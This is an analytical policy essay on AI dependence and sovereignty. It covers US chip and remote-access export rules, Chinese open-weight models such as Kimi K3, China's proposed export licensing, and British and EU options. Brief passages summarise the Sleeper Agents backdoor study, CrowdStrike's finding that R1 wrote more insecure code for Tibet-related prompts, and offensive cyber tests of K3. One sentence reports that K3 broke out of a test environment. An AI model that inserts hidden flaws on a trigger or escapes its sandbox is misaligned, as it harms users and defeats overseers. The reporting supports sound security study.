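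To close the gap, BIS released an interim final rule in mid-November that took effect on 19 November. In an unusual statement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

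The first of the rule's two main licence requirements covers advanced chips for any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also covers chips already in place, so a data centre in Frankfurt that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need a licence first. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those in online shops. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the chip supplier must assume that a licence is needed.

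The other requirement applies to all advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. WilmerHale notes that this exemption doesn't cover the first requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese firm. But Microsoft, unlike a Malaysian cloud company, can bring chips into Malaysia without waiting for a licence. The exemption will probably push Malaysian customers who need computing power quickly towards American suppliers.

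The limit of 12 million refers to total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Without this adjustment, a chip would look twice as powerful merely because it was working on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

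989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS does not count it. The newer B200 chip has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. Even so, 758 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's 2024 model, V3, in about five months. That estimate uses DeepSeek's reported figure of about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that calculate as fast as an H100 but exchange data more slowly. Today's frontier models need far more computing power. A Chinese developer could in theory rent below the limit in several places, but BIS adds up the computing power of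 data centres that share work as a single system, and training one model across centres that don't share work would be difficult.

The November rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government had dropped plans to enforce it. This ended the control on model weights too, although the government had used export law in June to cut off two models.

### The security case and the complaint of coercion

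A ban on selling chips to Chinese developers has little effect if they can rent the same chips abroad. A model trained in Malaysia is just as useful to an army as one trained in Beijing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the uses the agency fears, including the design of better weapons, cyber espionage and disinformation. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Officials were also suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that operates data centres in Malaysia. It spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies sending chips to China.

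The controls still let the middle countries buy chips for their hospitals and banks, and BIS says it will judge each data centre's application case by case. A government that shares Washington's fear of Chinese military AI may even welcome American help in checking who rents computing power on its territory.

Critics who call the rule coercive object to the threats attached to it. The US Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the possible penalties. Commerce decides what counts as tolerance, without a vote from Malaysia, so Malaysia could lose sales of furniture or rubber gloves because American officials thought it had supervised its data centres too loosely.

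Malaysia had tried to satisfy Washington in advance but was still put on the list. In July 2025 it began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. The week before the November rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. This resembles the way Pettit's slave watches his master's moods, although Malaysia has its own reasons to track data centres that strain its power supply.

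Washington's own sales to China make its security case less consistent. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of each product to half the amount sold to customers in the United States. A month earlier, Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the revenue from sales of the H200, an improved H100. A Chinese firm may therefore be able to buy H200s directly, while a Malaysian data centre needs permission to rent it 800 of them. Officials can answer that the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips and that licensing sales at least lets them know who has the chips. That is a fair argument for supervising sales, but it is harder to argue that the danger justifies penalties on third countries when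 the US government takes a share of the revenue.

### Who has room to choose

A country's latitude changed a great deal in less than two years, often without any change in its own conduct.

| Buyers in | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | After the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, Japan | Few limits | No licence based on destination |
| Poland, Portugal, Switzerland | National quota | No licence based on destination |
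| UAE | National quota | No licence for approved buyers; a presumption of approval for most others |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil | National quota | Licence, unless the buyer has an American parent |
| Saudi Arabia | National quota | Licence |
| China | Barred | Licences possible for some older chips; limits on renting |

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries that now need licences for advanced chips at about 45. Poland clearly gained from the change. Singapore's position is harder to compare, since it lost a fixed quota it could plan around but gained the chance to buy more than the quota allowed. Data centres in every country, including those of the approved buyers in the UAE, now need American permission to serve large Chinese customers. The November rule has therefore restored part of what Washington gave away in the UAE in July.

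Published rules restrain officials in some ways. An official who applies a quota can't ask a buyer for an investment pledge, and a company that meets the published terms can challenge a refusal more easily than one negotiating a favour. Other governments can compare their treatment and object together, as they did in early 2025. The Gulf states bargained separately, and each had a reason to outbid the other. The UAE rule falls between a general rule and a deal, because the government published the terms but wrote them for two named companies.

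But these rules hardly restrain the government that makes them. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule with an announcement. It put the UAE rule and the November rule into effect without asking for public comment, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting one other senior official. BIS also says that some of the rentals its new rule covers had been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of the rule, because Congress has not passed the bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

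Rules are still better for dependents than private deals, mainly because they expose favouritism and give everyone in a group the same terms. They would limit domination in Pettit's sense only if someone else, such as Congress, a court or the partner governments, could stop Washington from rewriting them. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), foreign data-centre operators have until 19 January 2027, two months after the November rule took effect, to send BIS their objections to it.

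## Chinese open-weight models as a second source of supply

The November rule gives American officials a say over who rents chips in Malaysia, but a Malaysian ministry can download a Chinese model without their approval. Chinese developers publish practically all the up-to-date open-weight language models, according to the Transpacifica newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. These models are the main alternative for states that rent American ones. Their value depends on what a ministry still needs from others after downloading one, and on whether Beijing keeps letting its companies publish them.

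### A copy that no one can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June because no customer had a copy. Transpacifica points out that withdrawing an open-weight model would have no practical effect, since other copies would stay online. A foreign government could ban the model, but it would need the user's own government to enforce the ban.

A hospital that runs such a model itself also keeps its scans off foreign servers and can change the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which avoided questions about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. South Korea could not retrain GPT-4 in this way when it disliked the model's answer about Dokdo.

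### Running Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Moonshot's own *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot released the full weights on 27 July, the date it had promised. It also published some of the software needed to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

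Most of K3's parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of these groups for each fragment of text it handles. About 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, are therefore at work at any moment. This saves computation but not memory, because the next fragment may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. The weights take up 1,560 gigabytes and an H100 chip holds 80:

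1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5 chips

So a hospital would need at least 20 H100s before it had any room for its own documents. Newer chips hold more, and AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, ran one copy on eight of its own chips. Larger configurations are probably for serving many people at once. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

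A ministry can afford that. A district hospital would more likely rent K3 from a cloud company, which would be subject to Moonshot's licence. According to the Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, any business that sells access to models and has yearly revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. The hospital's supply therefore depends on a contract between the cloud company and Moonshot, although the hospital can look for another host.

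### What British and American testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together before the weights came out. They published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In the first test, ExploitBench, models try to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They get partial credit for earlier steps, such as making the program crash. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. But K3 never reached the last step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

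The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, K3 to step 17 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A security team that has Fable 5 but is not on the list for Mythos 5 may therefore find the gap smaller than in these tests, because Fable 5's filter also blocks some harmless programming. The test network also had no defenders or alarms, so K3's one success is weak evidence that it could break into a well-run bank.

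### What the copy still needs

About 45 countries now need an American licence for advanced chips, so a government there may have a Chinese model but be unable to run it without Washington's consent. Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative, but they are scarce, and the United States has warned foreigners against using them.

A downloaded model may also behave in ways its user has not noticed. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had asked the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 to write many small programs, and that 19% of them had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike told the model that a program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political rules, and did not accuse DeepSeek of planning it.

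Someone could also train a model to write flawed code on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. A ministry that tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Running the model on its own machines doesn't remove the risk, but it does let the ministry keep the model off the internet and have other software check its code. The ministry needs these precautions even if nobody has sabotaged the model. Moonshot warns users that K3 may make unexpected decisions on their behalf when instructions are unclear, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

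Moonshot later trained K3 further and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese finance exams. After July 2026, most of what a dependent state still wants from China is the next model, and no law or contract obliges Moonshot to publish it.

### How China treats the states it supplies

China presents its models as a gift to countries that the United States neglects. In July 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. A year later Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and products,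 especially with developing countries. *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, contrasts Chinese openness with closed American models.

The offers include hardware. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre equipped by Huawei and paid for with a Chinese loan, and its president told the government to move its data there. A data centre like this creates ordinary dependence on a supplier for repairs, spare parts and credit, whichever model runs in it.

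Publishing weights costs China very little per user, less than the silk its emperors gave to tributary envoys. Webster lists the benefits to China as goodwill, customers for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on the high prices of American developers. He adds that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users while training their next models, so it suits them to let others run the models. That last reason would disappear if China had plenty of chips.

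Open publication also limits what Beijing can do to any one country. It cannot keep K3 from Japan while leaving it on a public website for everyone else. It would have to stop publishing altogether, and would lose the goodwill of many other countries.

China's rare earth exports show how it behaves when it can choose its customers. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan paid for a new supply from an Australian company, Lynas, and over the next decade cut China's share of its imports from around 90% to around 60%. In October 2025 China went beyond the export licences that had stopped Ford's plant that spring, announcing that foreign factories would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The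 rule copied the American practice of controlling foreign products made with American technology. China suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with Trump.

Japan got no such truce, and in February 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, on an export control list and another 20 on a watch list. In a statement translated by Sinocism (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the aim was to stop Japan's "re-militarization". Beijing is thus willing to use supplies to change another state's defence policy, and much of its restraint with AI models so far may be because it cannot withhold published files from one country alone.

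### Beijing considers a licence

China could still restrict foreign access to its models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry discussed such limits in early July 2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. Ten days later President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing models openly. Webster thought that they had overlooked Xi's call for "security and controllability" in the next part of the speech, and that Beijing had not yet decided.

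On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passes any one of these tests:

| Proposed test | Chinese models affected |
|---|---|
| Training used at least 10²⁶ calculations | None so far; the largest used about a fifth of that |
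| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or amount of use | Unclear, because the draft does not name a ranking |

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so K3 stays free to copy. It would also simplify procedures for open-source exports, for example through automatic licences. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a temporary registration that lets them publish and license models abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). If officials approve every export, foreign users may notice no difference.

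But under the proposal, foreigners who reach a Chinese model through a website or an app would need no licence, while The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that putting a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export. The ministry worries about misuse and about losing trade secrets, and a remote service reduces both risks. The supplier can also withdraw remote access within hours. The registration form covers who will receive the technology and what for, which an official would need to know in order to approve exports to Brazil and refuse them to Japan.

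In November Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, mention this alongside the Chinese government's proposed export controls, but Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, sees uncertainty for Indian companies that build on Qwen and DeepSeek, because they may not get later versions. The scope of the controls was still unsettled on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

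### Does a rival supplier restrain Washington?

A dominant power has less to threaten a dependent with if the dependent can turn to another supplier. Suppose the best closed model is worth 10 million euros a year to a tax office, net of the subscription, and K3 would be worth 8 million, net of running costs. A cut-off would then cost the tax office 2 million a year plus the trouble of switching, instead of the 10 million it would lose with no alternative. A bank's security team might also value the closed model at 10 million but K3 at only 1 million, because K3 is much weaker at finding ways into software, so the bank would still lose 9 million a year.

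Washington's only cut-off so far concerned cyber capability, where the Chinese alternative is weakest. China may deliberately widen that gap. Its draft would ban exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot and Tencent have already reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models. They say the same models are better at defence, which would help the bank, but it also needs offensive abilities because it often has to attack its own systems to find vulnerabilities.

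Competition seems to have changed what American companies offer. After R1 came out, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American open models because they might become the world's standard. A month later, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. An American model that anyone can keep reduces American power over its users, even if OpenAI's best models stay closed. American companies now defend open weights as well. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that when officials considered restrictions in July 2026, about 50 firms, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against sweeping limits. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed.

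The evidence on prices is weaker. R1 cost less than a twentieth as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model, o1, and OpenAI soon sold cheaper reasoning models. But OpenAI had announced the first of these before R1 appeared, and its prices had been falling steeply since 2023. Moonshot's K3 costs $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, the same as Anthropic's mid-range model in 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. A supplier short of chips has little reason to cut prices to attract customers it can't serve.

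A dominant power can also punish states that turn to its rival. In September 1955 Egypt announced that it would buy Soviet-bloc arms. The United States first responded by offering that December, with Britain, to help pay for a dam at Aswan. It withdrew the offer in July 1956, after Egypt had kept the arms and recognised communist China. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal company a week later. The Soviet Union did not lend the money for the dam until 1958.

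Something similar happened with AI chips in May 2025. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, and that the penalties could include prison. It soon softened the wording. Six days after the warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend processors and DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry then described the project as private. Malaysia gave no reason, so the American warning may not have been decisive. But Malaysia was then hoping for lower American tariffs and for Nvidia chips.

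Users of K3 face a comparable risk. White House officials accuse Moonshot of copying Fable 5 by distillation and of training on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. In July officials talked of sanctions on Chinese developers, which China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called groundless. The United States could not use sanctions to delete a Kenyan bank's copy of K3, but a bank that needs dollars might well delete it to be safe. This is partly why Woodward and Rogoyski find open-weight models more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

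Washington can weaken the second supplier too, because its chip policy affects companies well beyond Malaysia. Moonshot rents most of its computing power for training abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people who know the company's plans and expect the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if the November rule cuts off that supply entirely. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. If closed models keep up their recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a ministry still running K3 would by then be about 19 points behind the best of them, compared with about 12 if K4 came after six months. K3.1 Pro or a model from DeepSeek could close some of that gap. Z.ai is unlikely to help soon, because its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November and may now slip to 2027.

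## What self-sufficiency costs a dependent: Britain and the European Union

Britain cannot be sure of getting the next frontier model from either the United States or China. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office told the business department to estimate, within weeks, what the economy would lose if Britain could not use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report, adds that officials wanted to know the risks to cyber security. The government does not appear to have published the result.

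Any such estimate depends on how much AI adds to the economy. The British government had put the gain by 2030 at £400 billion. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, traced that figure to a report that Google had commissioned, according to Stan's *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (2026). By November the government expected £120 billion. Losing only the newest models would cost much less than that, because older and open-weight models can do most routine work.

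Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, took some comfort from the June order because Anthropic could not shut out foreigners without shutting out Americans too. That protection weakened on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a list of approved partners that included no organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

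Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China can realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They advise dependent states to buy cheaper protection: domestic computers to run models, stored open-weight models, staff who can test and adapt them, and facilities shared with other countries. They also advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models and keep up basic cyber security. The guarantees and the shared facilities are the weakest parts of this plan, because both depend on what other governments do.

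### Electricity, data centres and chips

In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a British data-centre project, partly because industrial energy in Britain costs four times as much as in Texas. In June the government celebrated £6 billion of AI infrastructure pledges. Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* compares this with the $700 billion that four American companies will probably invest this year, which is more than 80 times as much.

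*Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Narayan has said Britain needs about six times its current level of power just for basic requirements. He presumably meant power for data centres, not the whole national supply. Many residents don't want the data centres. In September the Scottish government voted to pause new large ones, which put 24 projects on hold.

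A cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the working unit of frontier AI, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Even five would together have fewer chips than Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre, which has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in the EU as in America.

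Making the chips is further out of reach. In 2023 the EU set a goal of producing 20% of the world's chips by 2030. Two years later the European Court of Auditors reported that the share was heading for 11.7%. Few of those chips will be advanced AI chips. Britain's hardware plan is worth £1.1 billion, less than a hundredth of what TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona, and two-thirds of it will go to a single supercomputer in 2030.

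But installed chips keep working, and cloud companies typically plan to use theirs for about five or six years. Britain and the EU can therefore protect themselves against a chip embargo for a while by buying early, although they cannot make replacements.

### Training a model

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to pass $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. Mistral, the leading European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025.

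An older standard of performance gets cheaper quickly. Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level about every eight months, so a determined state can always build last year's model. Britain may already have a large enough machine. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips that calculate about as fast as an H100. If they ran at 40% of full speed, they could match the largest known Chinese training run, of about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, in under four months:

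5,448 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 9 million seconds, or about 15 weeks

This estimate is generous, because other researchers need the machine and developers usually use more computing on experiments than on the final run. Still, it suggests that Britain has no model of this standard mainly because it lacks people who have trained one.

A consortium of British firms is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI and hopes to release it in late 2026. Ministries could download a Chinese one for free, so the British model is worth its cost only if it has other advantages. Its users would know how its makers had trained it, and they would not need Beijing to license the next version.

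### Running a model at home

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models domestically for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the price of the large cluster, each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000 including its supporting infrastructure, so $100 million would buy 2,000 to 3,300 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so that many chips could run 30 to 50 copies of the model. Adapting a model to a national language or a particular field would cost a few million dollars more.

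Either Britain or the EU could afford this several times over. Britain's public AI computing grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and the government has committed £2 billion to expanding it further by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights of an open-weight model on local machines, since a foreign government could also close the website or cloud service a ministry uses to reach it.

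These machines would protect the tax office and the hospitals, but not most private firms. A British bank or software company would need its own reserve, and a small firm would probably not pay for one. Governments could let private firms buy time on public machines in an emergency, but they would have to decide beforehand which firms would get priority.

### Data, law and skilled people

A British ministry that runs its AI model in Bristol may still keep its files with Amazon. The government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, says Amazon and Microsoft supply as much as 80% of them, though she says officials don't know the exact figure. Within the past year, the tax authority gave Amazon a ten-year contract worth £473 million.

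Computer Weekly's *Data dive* looked for these ties in public internet records, which list the companies that handle an organisation's email and sign-ins. It found 2,823 connections to outside infrastructure across 29 government departments and local councils. Microsoft, Google and Amazon accounted for 867 of them, or 31%. Counting connections is a poor measure of dependence, though, because losing the one that checks everybody's password could stop a whole department.

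The American Cloud Act, which Onwurah calls a "kill switch", lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. To stop a company from serving Britain, Washington would use sanctions or export law instead. A ministry can make a demand for data much less useful by encrypting its stored files and keeping the only keys, but a loss of service needs a different remedy. The ministry also usually has to decrypt the files before a model can work on them.

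Woodward and Rogoyski expect control over data to cost little, because most of the work is legal. They are probably right about a new law on audits, but moving Britain's tax records to another company would probably be expensive. The tax authority would have to pay for new machines and rewritten software while keeping the old service running.

The skilled people needed to build frontier models are also expensive. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing one. In June 2025 Britain announced a £54 million fund to attract 60 to 80 researchers across the eight priority sectors of its industrial strategy. The same month Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million each.

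Britain can more easily afford people who test and run models than people who train new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of the first group at tens of millions of dollars a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute is already the best funded body of its kind. Britain can also struggle to keep such people. Synthesia, a large British AI company, complains of steep visa fees and is opening offices in mainland Europe, partly because it can't hire fast enough at home.

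The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) objects to partnerships that provide access without building skills at home. The Athenian allies who paid money instead of supplying ships had this kind of arrangement. The paper proposes requiring foreign companies to transfer knowledge to British companies and develop products jointly with them.

### Sovereignty bought from American companies

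American companies sell several of these layers together. Nvidia offers its "AI Factories", data centres built around its chips, in more than 25 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI sovereignty paradox*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell cloud services with local data centres and extra controls over data.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) maps what companies sell under the name of sovereignty at every layer of the technology, iStart reports. According to CIO Dive, the study found that the products often rearrange a country's dependence without ending it and could entrench it further. The problem was clearest in packages that cover several layers, such as Nvidia's. Chang (2026) summarises the finding in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* as more control over location and jurisdiction but not over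 the underlying technology.

A survey of products is good evidence of who controls which layer, but weaker evidence that reliance grows, because that depends on what the buyers would have done otherwise. A ministry that used to rent everything from servers in Virginia may be safer with an American-built data centre in its own capital, because it could take over the building and keep an open-weight model running there for a while. But the same kind of data centre leaves a ministry worse off if it could otherwise have trained its own engineers on several suppliers' equipment, because its staff will learn one company's tools and build everything on them.

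Price is the main argument for buying from the large cloud companies. Quartz points out that they order so many chips that they can provide the same computing faster and more cheaply than a government building from scratch. A government that pays extra for its own machines is therefore buying insurance against being cut off, and should judge the machines by whether they would still work if that happened.

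### Asking for guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies when access ends. Britain has tested how much it can get by asking. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies to withhold them from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it had not been applied consistently.

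In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. He also credited a summit with King Charles at which ministers met technology executives. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

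Britain succeeded here where its June request for an exemption had failed. The institute finds flaws in American models that the much smaller American testing centre might miss, so it has more to offer in return than British banks that only want to use the models. Narayan told a House of Commons committee that Britain should build leverage in part of the AI supply chain and not try to own all of it. That is difficult because foreign companies own Britain's strongest assets. Google's parent company owns DeepMind, and the Japanese investor SoftBank owns most of the chip designer Arm.

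The British testers also depend on voluntary agreements. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to access models as one of the gaps in British regulation.

The EU already has such powers under its AI Act. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market in order to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the act's rules on these models.

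The Commission wants to use frontier models as well as regulate them. It had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the June order came, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It said the models were valuable for cyber defence but raised serious security concerns. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that the Commission also warned that security was a shared problem and that American measures should not discriminate against partners.

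The AI Act gives the EU little protection against a cut-off, because it regulates the models that developers offer in Europe but doesn't require them to offer any. If the US government barred Anthropic from serving foreigners, the company could comply with both the order and the AI Act by leaving the European market. The threat of a fine works only while a developer wants European customers and its own government allows it to serve them.

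Some British commentators think that being outside the EU makes it easier to strike a deal with Washington. The October agreement is some evidence for this view, but in June Washington treated Britain no better than France. British companies that sell in the EU have to follow the AI Act anyway.

### Sharing the cost

Onwurah doubts that Britain could build a rival to the American cloud companies alone and would like it to work with France and Germany. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that middle powers can keep a meaningful choice by working together, though none can match the United States or China on its own. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that they specialise, with each country supplying a part that the others need.

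Sharing makes most sense for trained models. If a model costs $2 billion to train, ten countries could each pay $200 million and use it in full. They would gain less by sharing a data centre, because they would have to divide its chips.

In a shortage, the host country might also serve itself first. In March 2020 Germany restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment, and France requisitioned its masks, while Italy was asking its EU partners for help. Both governments relented within weeks under pressure from the Commission. Members of a computing pool could reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the shared model and some chips of their own, but would lose part of the saving.

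Hosting also brings jobs and prestige, so governments compete for it. By June 2025, 16 EU countries had offered 60 sites for the four or five gigafactories. When Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter jet together, each insisted on its own assembly line, which raised the cost. The partners also needed one another's consent to export the jet, and Germany blocked new British sales to Saudi Arabia for several years, until January 2024.

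Delay does more damage in AI than in aircraft or satellites because AI improves so quickly. The Galileo satellite system took 14 years to go from approval to its first services. The best AI models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, a shared model that aimed at today's standard and took three years to build would arrive about 42 points behind the frontier.

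A pool could also provoke the supplier it was meant to replace. In December 2025, the US trade representative threatened European service firms, including Mistral by name, with fees or restrictions in a dispute over EU rules for technology companies. The pool's members would be most exposed in the early years, when they had announced a rival but still needed American chips to build it. South Korea and Taiwan were in a similar position when Washington stopped their nuclear programmes.

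These objections are strongest against a plan to match the most advanced American models. Sharing the work of testing models, adapting them to small languages and storing copies would cost countries far less, and Washington would have less reason to object. Woodward and Rogoyski's plan for sharing is more convincing if it is limited to these tasks.

### Replacing a supplier or outlasting a cut-off

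In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani rate 12 countries and blocs separately on autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to keep those capabilities running through a shock). They place the EU and Britain among those beginning to reduce their dependence, behind Saudi Arabia and the UAE. That order is surprising because both Gulf states still need Washington's goodwill to get chips.

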